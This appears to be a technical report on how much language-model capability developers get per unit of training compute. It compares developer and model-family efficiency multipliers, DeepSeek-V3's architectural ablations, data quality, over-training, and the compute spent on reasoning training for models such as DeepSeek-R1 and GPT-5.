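Among the ten named developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much training compute to match the capability of a model at the 90th percentile. This figure adjusts for developer and release period, so it measures how much models vary around their own developer's average.

If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a typical model is about 4 times more or less efficient than its developer's average. Two random models from the same developer would differ by more than a factor of 4 about half the time. The 3.5-fold gap between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, which came out on the same day, is therefore ordinary.

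In a more recent example from OpenAI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. Training efficiency doesn't account for the whole gap, because GPT-5 can reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 can't.

The 41-fold spread may arise partly because a developer tries new methods on one model, specialises another for a particular task, or gets better over the two and a half years the sample covers. Errors in the compute figures also widen the spread. An 18-fold error for one DeepSeek model, or a tenfold error for one OpenAI model, makes that developer's models look more different from one another than they are. The true spread is therefore probably narrower.

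A developer's name is not a good guide to a new model's efficiency. The most and least efficient of the ten developers differ by a factor of about 27 on average, which is less than the spread among models from a single developer. A regulator who applied Microsoft's average multiplier to an untested Microsoft model could easily be wrong by a factor of 4 in either direction.

### Small models and large ones

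Developer effects also change with the size of the models. The researchers ran the regression separately for the 61 models from the ten named developers that used less compute than the median and the 61 that used more. Converting the effects with each sample's own β gives very different multipliers:

| Sample | β | Microsoft over DeepSeek | DeepSeek over Meta | xAI over Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
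| All 809 models | 0.789 | 27 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 122 from named developers | 0.885 | 18 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 61 with less compute | 1.096 | 20 | 1.8 | – |
| 61 with more compute | 0.467 | 1.3 | 7 | 52 |

Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek almost disappears among models trained with more compute. The company's high multiplier comes mainly from small models such as the Phi series, so it is weak evidence of how well Microsoft would use 10²⁵ FLOP.

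DeepSeek also changes position, from behind Meta in the full sample to ahead of it in both halves. Its lead is larger in the half with more compute. These results agree better than the full-sample result with the direct comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Correcting DeepSeek's compute figures would probably widen its lead.

The 52-fold gap between xAI and Meta is much less convincing. Their effects differ by 0.802, which would convert to a multiplier of 10 at the full sample's β of 0.789. Among the models with more compute, β is only 0.467, so each unit of log-odds takes more compute to make up, and the multiplier rises to 52.

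Errors in the compute estimates may partly explain that low β. Overstating the compute of a few models at the top of the range makes their scores look low for their compute, which flattens the fitted line. The figures for GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both have this effect. Random errors in compute also flatten the line, especially when the models cover a narrow range. With better compute estimates, β would probably be higher and the gap between xAI and Meta smaller.

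Nvidia's results show how unstable the estimates from the sample of 61 are. Nvidia is the most efficient developer in the full sample, at about 13 times Meta's efficiency. Among the models with more compute, Nvidia is the reference developer, and Meta's effect of 2.028 makes Meta about 22,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. Differences in training methods could not be that large, so one or two Nvidia models with poor scores or wrong compute figures probably produced this estimate.

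The evidence that methods matter is stronger for small models. Among the ten developers' models, the first to reach an adjusted score of 15 percent was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. The one that reached it with the least compute was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. The study attributes roughly half of that reduction to shared progress and half to Nvidia's advantage as a developer. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into it, so the small FLOP count makes Nvidia look more efficient than it was.

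Some of the study's results hold up well. The researchers tried differently shaped curves, replaced their three periods with quarters or a smooth trend, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the named developers. The developer effects and shares of variation stayed similar. β rose from 0.64 in the earliest period to 0.80 in the latest, but the increase was well within the margin of error. Choices about dates and curves therefore don't explain the finding that developers differ. These checks don't address the wrong parameter counts or the repeated base models, so the multipliers for particular companies are much less certain than the general finding.

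### Efficiency by model family

Estimating one efficiency for each developer assumes that a company's models have a lot in common. The MIT regression builds on earlier work that grouped models more narrowly, by family. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. This work began with *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024).

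Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which condenses a table of scores into a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models. One number captured nearly 80 percent of the variation and three captured about 97 percent. They then related these capability measures to compute:

S = θ · log(C) + ν

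S is a model's capability, and each family has its own θ and ν. Within each family, the line relating capability to compute explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the main capability measure. But many families have only three to five models, and a straight line can fit so few points well by chance.

The same researchers also expressed each model's capability as effective compute, with the Llama 2 family as the reference. The equation gives a multiplier between any two families as well. If family A has slope θ_A and family B has θ_B, then A's multiplier over B at compute C satisfies

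log(M) = [(θ_A − θ_B) · log(C) + ν_A − ν_B] / θ_B

The MIT regression assumes equal slopes, which removes the term with C. If A's slope is 10 percent steeper than B's, A's multiplier grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

The close fit within families suggests that efficiency depends more on the training recipe than on the company. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families can each fit a line closely even if the two lines are far apart. A regression that estimates a single effect for Meta would treat the gap between those lines as variation within one developer. Ruan and colleagues used only base models in this analysis, so their results leave out the differences that fine-tuning adds.

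Estimating a separate slope for each family requires several models from that family, and a developer may have released only one. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) instead gave all families the same slopes but let each have its own starting level, which they interpret as the family's efficiency at turning compute into skill. One model is enough to estimate that level.

The method was tested on 12 benchmarks, with data from 30 model families. For each family, it predicted the larger models' scores using only the smallest model's scores. Its errors were generally similar to or lower than those of simpler methods, including one that ignored families and used only compute. On some benchmarks, though, a version that assumed no differences between families did about as well, so the family matters more for some abilities than for others.

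A regulator could use this approach when a developer has a small model that anyone can test and a larger one that nobody outside the company has tested. The small model's score gives an estimate of the family's efficiency, which helps predict the larger model's score. The prediction is less reliable if the developer changed its methods between the two models.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extended the approach by treating each model family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell curve that describes all families. When a family has only a few models, its estimate stays closer to the average, because an extreme result is likely to be partly luck. The MIT regression makes no such adjustment, so it can estimate a very high or low effect for a company with only a handful of models. The newer method also gives a range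 for an untested model's score instead of a single prediction. However, it depends on having many families and on their efficiencies following a bell curve.

A family effect partly reflects public information about how the developer built the model. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) predicted benchmark scores using design features, such as the mix of training data, along with model size and number of tokens. This improved predictions by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark, relative to using size and tokens alone.

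### Why efficiency depends on the subject

The MIT researchers repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Within a single developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 186 times as efficient as one at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress raised efficiency by a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and differences between developers mattered somewhat more. Compute still accounted for about three-quarters of performance at the frontier, though the same doubts about the compute figures apply. The researchers suggest that some developers worked specifically on mathematics.

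Maia Polo and colleagues found a similar contrast. They grouped the abilities behind their 12 benchmarks into knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Knowledge depended more on model size and training text, while the other two seemed to depend more on the model family. Fine-tuning on instructions greatly improved instruction following but had no clear effect on knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. They estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models with 13 billion parameters would exceed. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this score rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Base models scored close to the best fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro but far below them in mathematics. Developers can therefore improve a model's mathematics a great deal with training after the main run,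 which uses little extra compute, while gains in knowledge still depend heavily on the size of the base model.

The same may be true of coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That would fit the pattern, since GPT-4.5 scored highest on MMLU-Pro in the MIT data.

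A regulator worried about skill at mathematics or programming should therefore expect two models trained with the same compute to differ more in those skills than in their MMLU-Pro scores, even when the same company made both.

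## Tracing an efficiency gap to architecture, data and training method

DeepSeek-V3's multiplier over Llama 3.1 405B is about 33, or 16 after correcting for release date. Neither figure shows which of DeepSeek's choices produced the advantage. The cause matters for predicting an untested model's capability, because a gain from architecture may be larger or smaller in a bigger training run, and a gain from better training text may apply only to the subjects the text covers.

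### Two base models compared

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense transformer, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so nearly all of the 11.5-fold difference in training compute comes from the number of active parameters.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares DeepSeek's model with Meta's Llama as base models, before any post-training. One test measures loss per byte on the Pile, a public collection of text. It uses bytes rather than tokens because the two models split text into tokens differently. Llama's loss was 0.542, about 1 percent lower than DeepSeek's 0.548, which means Llama predicted the text slightly better.

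With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, DeepSeek would need about 1.25 times the compute to make up that 1 percent, which would reduce its multiplier to 9. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 includes a floor on the loss, and each improvement takes more compute close to that floor. Under that law, DeepSeek would need about 2.8 times the compute, and its multiplier would be only 4.

Both figures are far below 33. DeepSeek's advantage is larger on some benchmarks than in predicting text. Its base model scored 61.6 on MATH, compared with Llama's 49.0. It scored 65.2 to Llama's 54.9 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and 90.1 to Llama's 72.5 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The two models scored about the same on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, which test general knowledge in English.

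This pattern fits DeepSeek's training text, which was mostly English and Chinese and had a larger share of mathematics and programming than its previous model's. Post-training, including distillation from R1, probably added to the lead. But DeepSeek ran these tests itself and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the text, so attributing part of the lead to the text and part to post-training is a rough inference.

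### How DeepSeek-V3's techniques work

All but three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers contain 257 experts each. One expert processes every token. For the other 256, a routing step scores how well each matches the token and sends the token to the best eight. The model can therefore store a lot in its parameters while using few of them at a time. This saves training FLOP but requires more memory, because the chips have to hold all the experts.

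If the routing step keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing uneven use in the training loss, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's routing score. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts process a token but not how much weight their outputs get.

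DeepSeek tested this method with an ablation, an experiment that compares two models differing in one component. It did the same for multi-token prediction, a technique in which the model also learns to predict the token after next. These are the results for the larger of its two test models, which had 229 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active:

| Test | Balancing by penalty | Balancing by bias | Without multi-token prediction | With multi-token prediction |
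|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile loss (lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH | 37.2 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| HumanEval | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 53.7 |

At an exponent of 0.05, the lower loss from the new balancing method is worth about 13 percent more compute. The gain may not come from the bias itself, because in tests on smaller models, a penalty for uneven use of experts across a whole batch of texts worked just as well. Both beat a penalty for uneven use within each text. Looser balancing seems to help because it lets experts specialise in different subjects.

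DeepSeek's ablations don't compare sparse models with dense ones, and estimates from other sources of the gain from sparse experts vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reviews earlier comparisons and puts the gain at about twofold at most. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses threefold for DeepSeek's refined version. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, reports over sevenfold for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. It also finds that the gain grows with compute, which may be why older and smaller experiments found less. A factor of 2 to 7 would explain much of DeepSeek's advantage in predicting text, so sparse experts are probably the main source of its savings in FLOP.

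Multi-token prediction gets more training signal from each text. A small extra module predicts the second token ahead, and DeepSeek adds its loss to the main loss, weighted at 0.3 and later 0.1. In the larger test, the HumanEval score rose by 9 points, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain is about 15 more problems solved, in a single pair of runs. The Pile loss barely changed. The two models trained on the same number of tokens, but the extra module uses additional compute, so the table slightly overstates the gain at equal compute. The benefit is clearer once the model is in use, because the module can draft the second token in advance. The model keeps 85 to 90 percent of these drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

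DeepSeek's compressed attention mainly saves memory when the model is running and does little to reduce training FLOP. To generate a token, a transformer looks up stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek stores 576 and reconstructs the keys and values from them. For a text of 128,000 tokens, held in 16-bit numbers, this reduces the memory needed from about 510 gigabytes to 9. DeepSeek's evidence that the technique doesn't harm quality comes from tests of its previous model.

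Training in 8-bit precision saves memory and chip-hours, but doesn't reduce FLOP. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, developers usually rescale a whole table of numbers to fit its largest value, so a single extreme value can squeeze the rest towards zero. DeepSeek rescales small groups of numbers separately and regularly moves its running totals into higher precision. When it used coarser groups for one step of the backward pass, training failed on a test model with 16 billion parameters.

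DeepSeek needed some of its engineering to make sparse experts practical. The experts sit on different chips, and sending tokens between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that runs the transfers and calculations at the same time. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. These measures save chip-hours, not FLOP, but without them DeepSeek would have lost much of the benefit of its architecture while chips waited for data. A developer with weaker engineers might have chosen a dense model and needed more FLOP as a result.

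### Why separate gains don't multiply

Amodei has said that frontier companies regularly find improvements, many of them about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a few tenfold. Experiments suggest that the gains from separate improvements overlap, so multiplying them together may not explain a multiplier of 33.

The most detailed tests are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older or simpler one, and retuned the learning rate. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

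| Component | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding, which records word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation, which keeps values in a stable range | After each step to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, which adjusts the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several compared | Under 1.05 |

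The individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, multiply to 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For the changes since the original transformer of 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain only 1.33. Components are designed to work together, so removing one from a modern model can do more damage than its absence did in an older one. Adding up the gains from DeepSeek's ablations would probably overstate their combined effect for the same reason.

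Even with other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better training text and better tokenization added, the total efficiency gain is less than 100-fold. Epoch AI's 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to methods that help more as compute increases.

### Gains that change with scale

Suppose that developers A and B each have a loss that falls towards the same floor as a power of compute, with exponents α_A and α_B. When B uses compute C, A's multiplier is

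f(C) = k · C^(1 − α_B/α_A)

where k is a constant. A's advantage grows with compute if its exponent is the higher of the two, and shrinks if it is the lower.

Even a small difference in exponents can noticeably change an efficiency gap over several orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their modern transformer and 0.089 for one with older components, and they regard the two as nearly identical. With these exponents, if A is three times as efficient as B at 10²² FLOP, its advantage at 10²⁶ FLOP will grow to 4.5 times if A has the higher exponent and shrink to two times if A has the lower one.

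The LSTM's exponent was much lower, at 0.067, which is why the transformer's advantage over it grows so quickly with compute.

A developer's way of dividing compute between parameters and text can also matter more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the number of parameters. Its scaling law is

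L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is loss, N is parameters and D is tokens. Taking this law as correct, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute a developer wastes by following the 2020 advice. At two levels of compute, it gives:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan split | Chinchilla split | Multiplier of Chinchilla over Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
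| 10²⁶ | 34 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 330 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 130 |

Anyone who measured the efficiency loss from following the 2020 advice at 10²² FLOP and assumed it was the same at 10²⁶ would be wrong by a factor of nearly 40, though no competent developer would still follow that advice at the larger scale.

The experiments behind the exponents used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the exponents to large training runs is risky. The researchers estimate that methods available in 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that year's compute levels. Changing the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 percent can move that estimate as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000, so the 2023 methods' advantage is more certain than its size.

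Scale-dependent gains favour developers with a lot of compute, who get more from the same published method and can notice improvements that look minor in small tests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also describes them as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective.

### Selecting and writing the training text

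Epoch AI suggests that most algorithmic progress might come from better data. Beren Millidge makes the same case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees signs that architecture has begun to matter more, including DeepSeek's compressed attention. Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training text in their experiments, so their results can't show whether data accounts for most of the progress.

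For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each level of compute, they looked for the best balance between parameters and training tokens. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, instead of on loss.

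Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with only 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of later collections searched far more of the web and filtered it better, for example with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

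Here too, the gains overlapped. Patel and Han report that the text and recipe together became 1.57 times as efficient each year, which compounds to about 15-fold from 2019 to 2025. If the separate gains had multiplied, the improvement would have been 44-fold.

The data advantage may be smaller for large models. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to train on the same pages many times, and a large model can probably learn something useful even from mediocre pages. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because such text helps little with these tests. A coding benchmark might have produced a different ranking.

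Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which lets a developer choose the subject, difficulty and format of its training text. Microsoft used a great deal of it to train Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4 took 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and gives it an ECI of 131.2. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released the same month, took 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an ECI of 127.5.

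Meta's model used 7.4 times as much training compute as Phi-4 and scored 3.7 ECI points lower. Using the Llama 3.1 slope of 9.0 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, Phi-4's compute multiplier is about 19. The multiplier falls from 41 to 13 as the assumed slope rises from 5 to 15. The two models were released at about the same time, so the multiplier needs no correction for release date.

Some of this multiplier may reflect how well the training text fits the benchmarks. Synthetic exercises with worked answers can resemble test questions much more than ordinary web pages do, even if the developer never copies a test. If Phi-4's score were 5.1 points too high, as in the earlier WeirdML example, its multiplier would fall to about 5. The advantage would disappear only if the score were 11.5 points too high, which seems unlikely.

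Phi-4 probably got more capability per FLOP than Llama 3.3 70B, but the comparison can't show how much of that came from its training text. The models also differ in size and post-training, and Phi-4's compute figure leaves out the compute used by the models that wrote its synthetic data.

### Training small models for longer than is efficient

A developer with excellent methods may still get a low score per training FLOP because it wants a model that is cheap to run. Training is a one-time cost, but running costs grow with every use. A small model takes less compute per token, so the developer may "over-train" one, using far more text than would make the most efficient use of training compute.

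The usual rule is that, for fixed training compute, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, though the exact ratio depends on the scaling law and the budget. At 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the rule gives 77 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla law with the constants above gives 36 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens.

Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama 3 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. Dividing the compute by six times the number of parameters gives 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to the Chinchilla law, a model with 26 billion parameters could have reached the same loss on 2.3 trillion tokens with half the compute. An analyst who looked only at training compute would therefore underestimate the efficiency of Meta's methods by a factor of two.

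Over-training can still save compute overall. The 26-billion-parameter model would use 3.3 times as much compute as Llama 3 8B for each token it generates. After about 10 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved by running the smaller model would equal the extra compute used to train it. A company that expects more use than that has good reason to choose the smaller model.

Patel and Han say that frontier developers over-train by up to 100 times, partly because reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate a lot of text. If that means 100 times the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla law implies that the developer uses about five times as much training compute as it needs to reach the same loss. This estimate is rough, because researchers fitted the law to models trained on much less text per parameter.

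Over-training also affects the slope used to convert ECI points into compute, because Meta over-trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model much more than the largest. If the small model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, an efficiently sized model would have needed half as much. Using that lower figure reduces the slope from 7.9 to 6.7 and raises DeepSeek-V3's multiplier over Llama 3.1 405B from 38 to 47.

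## Allowing for reasoning training and compute spent on answers

DeepSeek's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 133.1 with V3 in December 2024 to 146.5 with V3.2 a year later, while estimated training compute rose only from 3.3 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 9.0 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for about one of the 13 points gained. Much of the rest probably came from training the models to reason and letting them write long answers, which adds little to the usual training-compute figure. An analyst who compares a reasoning model with an ordinary one can easily mistake this gain for a difference between developers.

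### Training on problems with checkable answers

A reasoning model writes out its working, often for thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers teach it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding exercises with test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base model using reinforcement learning alone.

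The model writes 16 answers to each problem. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for following a required format, then compares the rewards:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

A is an answer's advantage and r is its reward. The mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers to that problem. Suppose all 16 follow the format, but only 4 are right and earn an extra point. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

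DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without giving it examples of good reasoning, yet the model's answers grew longer during training and its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 86.7 percent. That further gain required more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce answers, but no more training.

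### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

For most language models before late 2024, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The post-training share has risen since then, but few developers publish it. Most of the available figures come from DeepSeek's reports and from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*:

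| Model | What the figure covers | Amount | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 5,000 chip-hours | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Reinforcement learning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Reinforcement learning | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and data preparation | 147,000 chip-hours | about 5.5% |
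| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | not published | over 10% |

The very low figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are misleading. Both companies first trained their models on reasoning examples from other developers' models, so their totals leave out much of the reinforcement learning behind their models' abilities.

Epoch AI had earlier put R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of V3's pre-training, on the assumption that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. The settings that DeepSeek later published suggest that this was several times too high. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped their length at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so R1-Zero can't have written more than 211 billion tokens. At two FLOP per active parameter to write each token and six to train on it,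 the total is at most:

8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (211 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than 2 percent of V3's main run, although it leaves out most of the compute for attention, which is substantial for long answers. R1 needed further training, but that took less than half as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's training.

R1-Zero's share of chip-hours was higher than its share of FLOP, at 3.8 percent of V3's main run, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text token by token. Estimating FLOP from chip-hours at pre-training utilisation will therefore overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning.

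Developers may also count different things as post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training the open model Olmo 3 took about nine days. Its developers ran each stage several times to find good settings, and evaluating the model between stages took a noticeable share of the compute. Another developer might count only the last successful run.

Developers of closed models have published little about how much compute they spend on reasoning training. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning compute, but OpenAI didn't publish the amount for either model. There seems to be no public figure for reinforcement learning's share of training compute in any closed frontier model of 2026.

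### DeepSeek from V3 to V3.2

DeepSeek's models are the best public case for studying the effect of reasoning, because the company kept building on the same base design. These are Epoch AI's figures:

| Model | Release | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI | Reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 | 139.9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 | 137.2 | No |
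| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 | Yes |

With the Llama 3.1 slope of 9.0, R1 has a compute multiplier of about 5 over the original V3, although DeepSeek released them less than a month apart. V3.2's multiplier over V3 is about 24. A slope of 15 would lower that to 6, and a slope of 5 would raise it to 360, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, but even 6 is large for one company in one year.

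The series rules out a few explanations, because the developer and most of the architecture stay the same throughout. The main architectural change in V3.2 was a form of attention that looks up only 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. DeepSeek says in its report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), that this change reduced the compute needed to process long texts but left scores about the same. To introduce it, the company trained the model on another 946 billion tokens. That took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6 percent of the compute for V3's main run, which is too little to explain much of the improvement.

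However, the series doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of longer answers or better data. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used their outputs to train the final model. It also created more than 1,800 artificial environments in which the model could practise using tools. Any of these changes could have raised the score.

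Even comparing V3 with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that V3 had already learned from an early version of R1, so the gap between the two probably understates what reasoning training added. R1's training also included ordinary fine-tuning on selected examples.

The gain from reasoning at length looks smaller when R1 is compared with the March update of V3. The update scored 4.1 points higher than the original V3 with the same listed compute, and R1's multiplier over it is less than 2. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the update too. Better post-training can therefore raise the score of a model that doesn't reason at length, and the measured benefit of reasoning depends on how good the model used for comparison is.

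### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models show a bigger reversal. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that GPT-5, released five months later, took only 6.6 × 10²⁵. But GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 137.7 for GPT-4.5. At the Llama 3.1 slope, GPT-5's multiplier over GPT-4.5 is about 130, far more than the 27-fold gap between the most and least efficient developers in the MIT study.

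The multiplier is rough because Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4.5's compute "likely" and its estimate of GPT-5's "speculative". If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 8,000, and there is about a one in four chance that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, however, considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 took more.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because post-training had become a better investment. Reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training spending the same.

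Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too much time, too many experiments and more training problems than OpenAI had. The company was also under commercial pressure, since Anthropic's models were better at coding. This account is plausible, but Epoch AI reconstructed it from outside the company. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that, with experiments included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

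The blogger tmychow disputes that the reversal means pre-training had stopped working in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The post uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how scores rise with compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra compute over GPT-4 would predict.

The ECI gives the same result. GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, which corresponds to 11.3 points at the Llama 3.1 slope. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 126.0, so the expected score is 137.3, almost exactly what GPT-4.5 scored.

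But that prediction allows for no improvement in methods over two years. At the *Rosetta Stone* estimate of about 7 ECI points a year, GPT-4.5 would score about 151 and GPT-5 about 147. GPT-5 scored slightly above its prediction, while GPT-4.5 fell 13 points short, so GPT-4.5 is the unusual one. Part of its shortfall comes from its lack of reasoning training, because the yearly estimate is based on leading models, which by 2025 included reasoning models.

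### Exchanging training compute for longer answers

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gain from reasoning directly. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100.

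They also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. The two effects contributed about equally, so each was worth roughly a threefold increase in pre-training compute. Extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so on this evidence, that much more inference compute improves capability about as much as tripling pre-training compute. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

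In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a gain requiring 100 times as much inference compute would require 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He argues that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute this much only because they started with so little.

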